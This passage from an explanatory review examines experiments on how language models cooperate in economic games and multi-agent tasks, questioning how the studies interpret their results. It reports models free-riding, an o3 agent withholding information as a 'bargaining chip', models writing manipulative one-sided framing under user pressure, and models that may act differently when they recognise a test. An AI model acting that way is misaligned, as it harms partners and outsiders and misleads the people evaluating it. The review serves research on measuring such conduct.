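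The set-up may have contributed to GPT-4's failure to take turns. In the 2023 preprint, the models had to answer with a single token, roughly one short word, which left no room to write out any reasoning. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began taking turns from round 6. They found that the same prompting also improved coordination with human players. This is their most relevant result for cooperative intelligence because it isolates a missing step between predicting what a partner will do and acting on that prediction.

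Some later models coordinate better. *FAIRGAME* (2025) also used a repeated Battle of the Sexes. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Coordination here means choosing the same option, so a high rate does not show that a pair has learned to take turns. Two players could also coordinate by always choosing football, which would give one of them 100 points and the other 70.

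### Free-riding in public goods games

A public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and everyone gets an equal share regardless of what they put in. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran such a game for 15 rounds with seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6. Each agent received 20 tokens per round. If all seven are in one group, each contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

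Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, members could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away. The agents saw anonymous records of one another's behaviour but could not communicate. Each agent had a separate allowance of 20 tokens for sanctions. Including that allowance, an agent would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

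The experiments ran from January to March 2025 and compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.71 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the game was based on. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.39 on average. The researchers classed contributions of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding, and 69% of o1-mini's contributions fell in that range.

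The last column of the table was calculated from the game's rules, not taken from the paper. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, the average payoff should therefore be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution.

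| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff | Payoff without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 46.83 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 41.40 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 48.07 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 30% | 36.95 | 47.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69% | 39.83 | 43.2 |

The model that contributed the most did not earn the most. GPT-4o's agents contributed five tokens fewer than Llama's but hardly punished anyone, and they ended up with more tokens. Agents using o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini's, yet finished with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if none of them had contributed or punished. The o3-mini figures come from a single run, and the others in the table come from five. Judged by contributions alone, o3-mini would seem much more cooperative than o1-mini,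 although o3-mini's agents earned less as a group.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasons the agents gave. Agents from models that became more cooperative over time were 63 percentage points more likely to offer cooperative arguments than agents from models that increasingly defected. The researchers attribute success to "pro-social" thinking, but their example from Llama-3.3-70B is ambiguous. Llama wrote that a full contribution would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But each token returns less than a quarter of its value to the contributor, so the contribution itself lowers Llama's payoff. Llama also wrote that other members might reward it, which would be a sound selfish reason to contribute. Its generosity might therefore come from goodwill, a strategy for earning rewards, or a misunderstanding of how the project pays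 out.

The example from o1-mini is easier to interpret. Its reasoning is that contributing nothing maximises its own payoff because its group has no way to enforce contributions. This is correct for a single round but weaker as a long-term plan, since agents could join the group with sanctions in any round and o1-mini's agents did so only 28% of the time. A group of skilled selfish agents might have used the sanctions to make contributing worthwhile for each of them.

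Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, examine reasoning in games that include a public goods game played only once. The others include the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other must accept, and the ultimatum game, where the other can refuse and leave both with nothing. As their title suggests, they link giving with spontaneity and greed with calculation, an idea taken from research on people. In a public goods game played once without sanctions, contributing nothing is always best for the individual. A reasoning model that gives less in this game has found the selfish optimum and acted on it. This is evidence about its disposition but not about its skill at reaching agreement.

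Li and Shirado compared reasoning and non-reasoning models within the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families. This tests the effect of reasoning better than comparing o1-mini with Llama, which differ in many other ways. Affonso made similar comparisons over ten cooperation games and found little effect. The cooperation rate was 39.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 39.3% for its thinking version, and 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.5% for its thinking version. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, at 36.6% compared with 31.0%. Free-riding by OpenAI's early reasoning models therefore does not show that reasoning generally makes models selfish.

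### Twenty-five models in thirty-eight games

Affonso's study is by far the broadest of these experiments. It covers 25 models from seven developers, 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Ten of the 38 games measure cooperation, and the others cover coordination, competition, trust, fairness, negotiation, risk and strategic depth (how many steps ahead a player reasons). Players knew the number of rounds in advance. The newest models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were current in early 2026 but now have successors.

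Affonso's central finding is that the models behave similarly in competitive and coordination games but very differently in cooperation games. Affonso measures similarity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. Cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. That gap is 1.77 on Cohen's *h*, a scale for comparing two proportions on which 0.8 counts as large. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in Prisoner's Dilemmas played once.

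The models' coordination rates are similar but not excellent. They range from 0.62 to 0.85, and two players choosing at random between two options would match half the time. Affonso also counts matching pennies as a coordination game, although one player wins it by matching and the other by not matching. The measure of strategic depth has a problem too. In one of its five games, each player asks for between 11 and 20 dollars, and both get what they asked for if the requests total 20 or less, but the lowest possible total is 22. The paper gives 15 each as the equilibrium, but under the rules as written the lower request wins, so the players should undercut each other down to 11. The models may well have similar strategic abilities, but these measures are weak evidence that they do.

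The difference in cooperation is far too large for such details to explain. The table shows the overall cooperation rate for some of the models, how often each cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected, and what it did at the end of ten-round games. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
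| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The last round is the most informative because a selfish agent no longer has a reason to cooperate, as its partner can't return the favour or retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 all stop cooperating in this round, round 10, as a skilled selfish player would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperates in more than half of its games, while people usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they might just not be reasoning backwards from the end of the game.

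If this cooperation reflects a value, a norm of returning favours would fit better than a fixed weight on the partner's payoff. As the first section showed, no fixed weight makes cooperation conditional in a single round, yet Opus 4.6 responds very differently to cooperators and defectors. Affonso's centipede game, where two players take turns to end the game or pass, could help rule out an oversight. A player that reasons backwards ends that game at its first opportunity. If a model did so and still cooperated in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, its cooperation would be much stronger evidence of a preference.

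Selfishness alone does not explain how GPT-5 Nano plays. Against tit-for-tat, one of Affonso's scripted partners, an agent that defects in all ten rounds of the canonical game earns 14 points, while one that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last earns 32. GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of its partner, so with partners that reciprocate it earns less than half of what a clever egoist would. Gemini 3 Pro, whose cooperation rate is 37 times GPT-5 Nano's, plays more like a clever egoist.

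Affonso also distinguishes "strict reciprocators", which occasionally cooperate after a defection, from "grudge-holders", which almost never do. The figures cannot support that distinction, because neither tit-for-tat nor a player that retaliates forever cooperates immediately after a defection. The two strategies differ only once the partner starts cooperating again. GPT-4.1 also meets the paper's criteria for a grudge-holder, though Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

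Comparisons between the cheaper and more expensive models need care because the two groups faced different partners. The 16 models in the first group, mostly cheap ones, played one another as well as scripted strategies, with five trials per pairing. The nine frontier models played only scripted strategies, once each. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to partners who had cooperated in 72% of previous rounds, compared with only 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates as before, its cooperation after the first round would rise from about 37% to 51%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 32 points to 17. This adjustment is rough and probably too large, since some partners cooperate more with Opus because Opus cooperates with them. Even so, much of the increase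 in cooperation that Affonso links to model capacity may come from the choice of partners.

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but rates vary widely among models from the same developer. They range from 39% to 72% for Claude models, 8% to 57% for Google's and 2% to 54% for OpenAI's. The four frontier Claude models are closer together, between 69.0% and 71.5%. The paper relies on descriptive statistics for this comparison because there are too few models per developer for formal tests.

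The trends over time are similarly uneven. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The larger models do not follow these trends. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, up from 23.0% for GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. The paper also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, which is impossible because GPT-4o Mini already defects about half the time. The 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's. GPT-5 Mini defects 94% of the time, slightly less than twice as often as GPT-4o Mini. A company that relied on the older model's behaviour would still have reason to test the new one before switching.

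### Tilli's objections and the case for simple games

The experiments above let us check the four objections in Tilli's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation: the games are too simple, models are sensitive to framing, they pursue goals weakly, and they may recognise that they are being tested.

A result from a simple game may not carry over to richer situations, and often does not carry over even to another simple game. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94% of its tokens in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, more than any other model. In Affonso's games it cooperated 19.9% of the time, a lower rate than 20 of the other 24 models, and did so slightly more often after a defection than after cooperation. The two studies used different rules, partners and prompts, any of which could contribute to the gap, so neither figure is a general measure of Llama's cooperativeness. Affonso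 reports mixed evidence on bargaining. Models with high cooperation rates did not demand less in negotiation games, but Claude models demanded less than OpenAI's newest models.

The evidence on framing is mixed. Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options, the currency and the cover story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in all but two versions, both with payoffs in coins. None of these changes got it to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. But a single remark about mistakes restored its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tilli cites *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, in which Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari set out to separate the effects of framing and game structure. Affonso planned to vary cover stories, goals and personalities but did not do so on a large scale, so the effect of framing on the most recent models remains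 largely untested.

Tilli also worries that models have learned the classic games from training. Replacing words like "defect" with neutral labels does little to address this, because payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are just as recognisable. When explaining its choices, GPT-5 Nano used the word "equilibrium" three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and may be applying a textbook answer for rational players to partners that do not behave like them.

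Tonini and Galke provide the clearest evidence for weak goal pursuit. They ran tournaments with three small open models from 2025, telling each agent to maximise its personal score, its team's score or both. When the goal was personal, Cogito 14b cooperated in 50% of rounds, compared with 22% for Qwen3 14b and 21% for Phi4 reasoning. Cogito also did worst on questions about the rules, the state of the game and its opponent's behaviour. The other two models cooperated most when they played both teammates and rivals, and mainly with their teammates, while Cogito made little distinction between them. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito's cooperation came from bias or superficial pattern matching. Three models are too few to establish a general link, but Cogito's results show that a model can cooperate often while understanding the game poorly.

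This objection is weaker for newer models. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate dropped from 54% to zero in the last round, the only one where defecting carried no risk of retaliation. That drop would be unlikely if the model did not understand its incentives. The objection now applies more to models that keep cooperating in the last round, because they may not realize that they can defect without retaliation, or they may realize it and choose to cooperate anyway.

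Awareness of being tested is the hardest problem to assess. Tilli cites several papers from 2024 and 2025 on models that change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, and she thinks the risk is especially high in scenarios unlike anything models encounter in real use. These games fit that description. Affonso's prompt, for instance, begins by telling the model it is playing a game with another player. A model might cooperate because it expects evaluators to approve, or defect because it takes the exercise for a test of game theory. The cooperation rates above don't rule out either possibility.

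Tilli grants that the outcomes of simple games are easy to classify as cooperative or uncooperative, and as more or less fair, and she would reserve such games for testing predictions. The last-round results suggest that if Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played ten rounds of the canonical Prisoner's Dilemma, both should cooperate for nine rounds and Gemini should defect in the tenth, finishing with 32 points to Claude's 27. Affonso's data cannot confirm this prediction because the frontier models never played each other.

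## Experiments that separate unwilling agents from unable ones

A low cooperation rate in a Prisoner's Dilemma is hard to interpret, partly because an agent scores higher by defecting. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Advait Yadav, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut removed that incentive by giving agents a job in which they lose nothing by helping others. They then automated parts of the job to find out which part each model was failing at.

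### A game in which helping is free

Ten agents, all running the same model, work at a fictional company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's market data, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks any number of times. Each submitted task earns the agent $10,000, and a new task replaces it.

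An agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends, so sending doesn't change its own payoff. A purely selfish agent that expects no favours in return would therefore be indifferent between answering a request and ignoring it. An agent that gives any positive weight to its colleagues' payoffs should answer. The prompt gives agents another reason to answer, because it tells them to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. Agents can also send false values, which halve the revenue from the recipient's task without changing the sender's payoff.

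The group does best with a simple policy in which each agent asks the listed holders for every piece it lacks, sends whatever others request and submits each task as soon as it has all four pieces. A task then takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents working on two tasks at a time can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged slightly more, 204, because copies of the pieces spread during the game and agents had fewer to request.

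Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times and compared the results with this ceiling of 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's groups completed the most tasks, 161 on average, and GPT-4.1-mini's completed the fewest, 12. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, a third as many as o3-mini, a smaller and generally less capable model.

### Automating one side of the exchange

A group may finish few tasks because its agents do not share, do not ask for what they need or do not submit finished tasks. To separate these failures, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange in the game. In one condition, the program requested every missing piece for each agent in every round. The agents still decided whether to answer, so the researchers read a low score as a failure to share. In the other condition, the program truthfully answered every request. The agents still had to ask for the right pieces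 and submit their tasks, so a low score was evidence of poor execution.

The table gives the results for six models as percentages of the ceiling.

| Model | No automation | Replies automated | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |
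| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |

Three of the OpenAI models in the table finished over 90% of the possible tasks when they could count on replies, but under 20% when the program made the requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models can do the job but are failing to cooperate. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite profile. It gives others what they ask for but is poor at getting what it needs, like the considerate but unskilled buyer in the supply deal. The other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini, fell well short in both conditions.

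High scores in this experiment are easier to interpret than low ones. To reach 99.1% with requests automated, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents had to be willing to share, able to handle incoming requests, and prompt in submitting their tasks. A low score could come from a failure in any of these.

### Why did o3-mini do worse with less to do?

Without automation, o3-mini agents answered 94.6% of requests, so they do not seem unwilling. Automating the requests left them with one less job, but their output fell by two thirds, from 103 tasks to 35.

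The agents answered a smaller share of requests in this condition, 76.5%. But they also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, down from 95.4%. An agent that does not submit a finished task loses $10,000 and costs the group the same amount, so neither selfishness nor obedience to the group's goal explains the delay. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall in this condition to agents withholding, delaying or falsifying information, which overlooks that the agents still had to submit their own tasks.

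The published averages also give a rough estimate of how much information the agents sent. With requests automated, o3-mini's groups exchanged 23.3 messages per finished task, compared with 3.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Using each model's response rate to divide these messages into requests and replies gives about 350 deliveries per game for o3-mini's groups and about 310 for Gemini's. Yet Gemini's groups finished 202 tasks and o3-mini's only 35. The same calculation gives about 320 deliveries for GPT-5-mini and 440 for o3, the other two models supposedly unwilling to share. Message counts varied widely between runs, and the averages do not show how many deliveries were duplicates or how many pieces each contained. Still, the agents seem to have sent a lot of information that did not lead to finished tasks.

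Overload is one possible reason. An agent that has to read and answer a stream of requests may lose track of its own tasks, and an evaluator who looks only at the group's output could mistake this for unwillingness. In an appendix, Yadav and colleagues doubled the group to 20 agents and report that o3-mini's submission of ready tasks fell from 95.4% to 46.8%. They suggest that agents struggle to process requests as the number of partners grows. However, the 46.8% is the 187 tasks the larger group finished divided by 400, roughly the maximum for 20 agents. Dividing the smaller group's 103 tasks by 200 gives 51.4%, so the decline on the same measure was slight. By the estimate above, o3-mini's agents also received only about two requests per turn when requests were automated. Overload remains possible, but the larger groups provide little support for it.

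Other figures in the paper need similar care. The response rate for the same o3-mini runs without automation is 94.6% in the main results but 70.5% in the appendix. If the appendix figure is right, o3-mini's willingness to answer did not fall when requests were automated. The 60.7% submission rate also cannot be the simple share of ready tasks that were submitted. Ten agents with two tasks each can leave at most 20 unsubmitted, so a group that finished 35 would have submitted at least 64% of its ready tasks. The measure may count a task again for every round it waits.

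Measures of withholding can also disagree because they count different things. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), training led agents to disclose more of their private facts. Yet the share of conversations that a judging model marked as containing withheld information barely changed (18.5% to 18.7%).

A third condition, in which the program both made the requests and submitted every completed task, would help explain o3-mini's drop. The agents would only have to share information, so any remaining shortfall would be much better evidence that they were withholding it, though they might still be missing some requests.

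### What the agents wrote

Each turn, the prompt required agents to explain their strategy in a field labelled "private thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such language in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. The game had no market, but o3 wrote about trade and bargaining and called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

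The figure for o3-mini was 0.1%. Its entries came from runs that averaged only 27 finished tasks, so good group performance does not explain why such language was nearly absent. The automated test put o3 and o3-mini in the same category, but their entries suggest that they failed for different reasons.

Even o3's entries can be read in more than one way. In one, it planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Senders keep their copies, but o3 may have thought that sending a piece meant giving it up, a mistake the prompt's instruction to "transfer" information could have encouraged. In other entries, o3 did seem to be holding out for a trade. That could make sense for a selfish agent that expects its partners to share only in return for something, since giving a piece away would weaken its later bargaining position, but it makes little sense for an agent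 told to maximise the group's revenue.

Yadav and colleagues argue that the entries reveal deliberate choices, though they grant that models may rationalise. They describe the entries as reasoning that agents produce before choosing their actions, but the required response format puts the list of actions first. An entry may therefore be an explanation written after the choice, especially in models that do not reason at length before answering.

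### Instructions, payments and hidden earnings

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first spelled out the best policy: request everything you need, send what others request and submit as soon as you can. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid the other agents' earnings, public system messages and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. The table shows the percentage change in the number of finished tasks under each remedy.

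| Model | Explicit instructions | Payment for sharing | Hidden earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6 | +190.7 | +22.1 |
| o3-mini | +25.3 | +19.6 | +29.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3 | +74.5 | +48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9 | −4.7 | −15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

Three lines of instructions nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output, from 79 tasks to 157. They should not have made much difference if the model was unwilling to help. Yadav and colleagues explain the gain by treating GPT-5-mini as limited by competence, although their automated test had classified it as limited by cooperation. The original prompt already told agents how to send information when someone requested it, so the new instructions mostly added a routine for asking and submitting. GPT-5-mini's groups went from 10.6 messages per finished task to 3.3, but they still answered only 62% of requests, up from 45%.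 This suggests that better organisation contributed at least as much as greater generosity.

The instructions also ordered the agents to share, so obedience may explain part of the gain. A model that shares when told exactly what to do, but not when given a general goal, differs from one that refuses because its principal can fix the problem by writing a better prompt.

Payment helped o3 most, nearly tripling its output from 34 tasks to 100. This fits an agent that shares information only when it gets something in return, and together with o3's written explanations it is fair evidence that unwillingness contributed to its low score. But payment seems to have affected more than sharing, since the percentage of requests o3 answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while its measured submission rate rose from 44.6% to 77.4%. A bonus may also signal what the designers want, and a model could respond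 to that signal instead of the money.

Hiding earnings helped every model except Claude Sonnet 4, whose decline was within the range of variation between runs. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, though only from 12 tasks to 25. Rivalry between agents could explain the improvement, but the experiment does not show that it was the cause, because the same change also shortened the prompt and removed the agents' earlier reasoning.

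*DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) more clearly separates encouraging agents to help from telling them how. Its agents share a goal, but each sees only its own tools and can contact only its immediate neighbours, so a request may have to pass through several agents to reach the right tool. Agents using Qwen3.8 27B completed 5.2% of tasks. Instructions to seek help, return useful results and forward requests raised this to 7.8%, while giving the first agent the route to each tool raised it to 33.6%. A rule that forwarded every request to every neighbour reached 40.6%. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from not knowing whom to ask. The preprint is rough, and its discussion describes several conditions missing from its results table, so these figures need replication.

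Yadav and colleagues phrase "More Capable, Less Cooperative" as a question in their title, and their data are too limited to answer it. The correlation between the models' general capability, taken from a ranking based on users' votes, and the number of tasks they finished was 0.16. With only eight models, the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The contrast between o3 and o3-mini is striking, but it is a single pair. All eight models are from the 2025 generation, and each played only with copies of itself.

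### Pressure from a user

An agent that is good at finding fair agreements can also neglect outsiders because its user wants it to. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) tested this with DiffCoop-Civic, a set of ten invented local disputes. In one, merchants want to keep roadside parking where others want protected bike lanes. Another concerns conditions for a temporary homeless shelter. Each dispute has four affected groups, and the model assists one side.

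To test skill, the researchers asked models to propose a fair compromise and, separately, to pick out the most manipulative of several strategies. A judging model scored the answers on five-point scales. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet scored at or near the maximum on these tasks, with no sign of manipulation. The five other models did not take these two tests, so the near-perfect scores apply only to the two Claude models.

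The researchers also measured how all seven models responded to pressure. In the first version, the user asked for a persuasive two-minute statement that was open about another group's strongest concern. In the second, the user asked for "the sharpest possible framing", with caveats kept brief and the opposition's concerns kept from dominating. Across the 70 combinations of model and dispute, the second request raised the average manipulation score by 1.17 points and lowered the average score for preserving dissent by 1.67.

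An evaluator who tested only the more blatant request would have considered Claude Haiku the safest of the seven models. When the user asked it to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed, Claude Haiku refused or redirected every time and got the best possible score for avoiding manipulation. Under the subtler pressure, its manipulation score was 2.6, the highest of the seven.

The changes in score reflect both disposition and obedience. The first request told the model to acknowledge an opposing concern, while the second told it to keep caveats brief, so a model that followed both would lose points on dissent. Shah and colleagues did not test a request for a persuasive statement that left the treatment of other groups to the model. They therefore measured how easily a user can get a model to stop considering outsiders. This bears on how a model weighs outsiders against its principal,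 but it does not show how much weight it gives them when the user expresses no view.

An added system prompt could undo part of the damage by instructing the model to identify the affected groups, preserve opposing concerns and redirect manipulative requests towards legitimate alternatives. For GPT-5.4 under subtle pressure, the prompt lowered the manipulation score from 2.1 to 1.3 and raised the dissent score from 3.2 to 4.4.

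This is a small pilot, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and the main judge was a Claude model. A second judge usually scored within one point of the first, but their scores for preserving dissent matched exactly only 45% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. The average shift is larger than this disagreement, so it is probably real, but small differences between models are not reliable. In a simple keyword count, the share of answers mentioning all four groups also fell, from 83% to 41%, mostly because of the smaller open models. Claude and GPT-5.4 still mentioned nearly as many groups as before, so their lower scores reflect how they treated opposing concerns more than whether they mentioned them.

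### Testing one property at a time

In her essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli proposes examining one property at a time. For o3, evaluators would test its possible motives and skills separately instead of giving a single verdict on its group output. Evaluators can also infer ability profiles from contest scores, but direct tests make it easier to vary the wording and rule out other explanations.

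Tilli's list includes positional preferences, such as spite and a wish to end up better off than others. To test o3 for these, an evaluator could let it choose between a split where it and another agent get $10 each and one where it gets $8 and the other gets $2. Selfish and caring agents would both choose the first split. Only an agent that wants to be ahead, or one that has misread the question, would choose the second. Asking o3 to state the payoffs first would help rule out a misreading.

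Another item is whether an agent proactively searches for Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. This tests more than skill, because the agent has to search without being asked. In the supply deal, an evaluator could show a model both firms' payoffs and ask which exchange of favours both would accept, a question with a correct answer. The evaluator could then have the model negotiate for the buyer and see whether it suggests early payment unprompted. A model that answers the question correctly but never suggests early payment in the negotiation has the skill and does not use it. The reason might be indifference, although a selfish agent would also have wanted the $6,000.

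Tilli's entry on trustworthiness covers keeping commitments even when that requires a sacrifice, and not making commitments the agent may be unable to keep. In *CooperBench* (2026), paired coding agents often told each other their plans and then did not follow through. The benchmark classes this as a capability gap, along with failing to communicate key information and failing to anticipate what a partner is doing. Before treating a broken promise as a sign of bad faith, an evaluator should therefore check that the agent keeps promises that require no sacrifice.

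A more recent set of tests, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), scores cooperativeness as a single tendency from −3, where an agent refuses to work with others even when the stakes are very high, to +3, where it insists on working together no matter what. Near zero, moderate incentives can override its leaning. The battery treats one-sided charity as a separate trait so that a preference for teamwork isn't confused with concern for others. But its scoring assumes that the agent's ability doesn't limit its answers, and o3-mini's results show that this can be hard to establish.

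Tilli's example of work on a single property is a set of decision-theory questions by Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and three colleagues, which is now a benchmark called DTBench. The questions concern situations in which an agent's choice is informative about what similar agents will do. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DTBench contains 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, of which 407 test capability and 130 test attitudes.

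A Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy is such a situation. Suppose the copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability *q*, and the payoffs are those in the first section. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* on average and defecting *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so the agent should cooperate if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't affect the copy's, and defecting has the higher payoff whether the copy cooperates or defects, so the agent should defect whatever *q* is.

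This example, which is not taken from DTBench, can produce two kinds of question. The first is what evidential decision theory recommends when *q* is 80%. The correct answer is to cooperate, and a model that answers differently has made a mistake. The second is what the agent ought to do, which philosophers still disagree about. A model's answer to that question reveals an attitude, and marking it right or wrong would make the score depend on the examiner's own view.

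*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how to score capability and attitude separately. On the capability questions, the evaluator compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy expected from guessing, which varies because questions have between two and thirteen options. On the attitude questions, the evaluator records how often the model's answers agree with each of the two theories. An answer may agree with both theories or neither, so the two rates need not add up to 100%. The evaluator sets aside responses that do not clearly select one option, so that formatting errors are not counted as attitudes.

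Separate scores let researchers test whether models that reason better about these problems also favour one theory. Neither score measures prosocial disposition. A purely selfish agent that accepts evidential decision theory will cooperate with an exact copy because it expects 3 points instead of 1, while a selfish agent that accepts causal decision theory will defect. Many experiments pair a model with itself, so some of the cooperation they record could in principle come from selfish evidential reasoning.

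Written answers are also only indirect evidence of what an agent will do. GPT-4 correctly predicted that its partner in the Battle of the Sexes would alternate, but still failed to take turns. Tilli adds that current models' propensities probably come mainly from training them to be harmless and helpful, and may be a poor guide to those of future agents trained for other purposes. She therefore recommends tracking how these properties change as agents become more goal-directed and harder to exploit.

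## Tests with unfamiliar partners

In the office game of Yadav and colleagues, every model worked only with copies of itself. Copies share habits, which can be mistaken for skill at cooperating. Suppose one developer's agent plays the Battle of the Sexes by taking turns, always starting with football, and another developer's agent takes turns starting with ballet. Neither ever changes its plan. Tested with its own copy, each agent coordinates in all ten rounds, and both players earn 85 points under the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used. When the two agents play each other, they choose different events in every round and earn nothing.

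Cross-play means testing agents with partners they did not train with and that their developers did not design them for. It exposes agents that have overfitted to one another's behaviour. Without such tests, according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), researchers may mistake this overfitting for progress.

### From many environments to many partners

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to settings with several agents. It separates the environment and its rules from the other agents, and defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve goals that represent mutual gains across a wide range of both. Collective capability, as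 Sourbut and colleagues define it, describes a group playing one game, so it doesn't measure how a member of that group would do in another.

Each test combines an environment, a strategy for the unfamiliar partners and a rule for the mix of players. In a resident test, copies of the tested agent outnumber the unfamiliar partners. A visitor test reverses the proportions. Resident tests show whether a group keeps cooperating when a few strangers join, some of whom may try to exploit it. Visitor tests show whether an agent can recognise and adapt to the conventions of a group it joins.

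Both tests come from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). Melting Pot is a set of simulated worlds for agents that learn by reinforcement, or trial and error from rewards. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both tests using the example of a self-driving car manufacturer. The manufacturer does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, most of the traffic, so the cars have to work in either case.

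A third test uses only copies of the tested agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like it. In Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot worlds, players harvest berries that grow poorly if the river gets too dirty. An agent that harvests and never cleans can do well as a visitor among cleaners, but with its own copies it soon runs out of berries. Developers can easily train for this case, so Leibo and colleagues use it to diagnose failures and do not count it as a test of generalisation.

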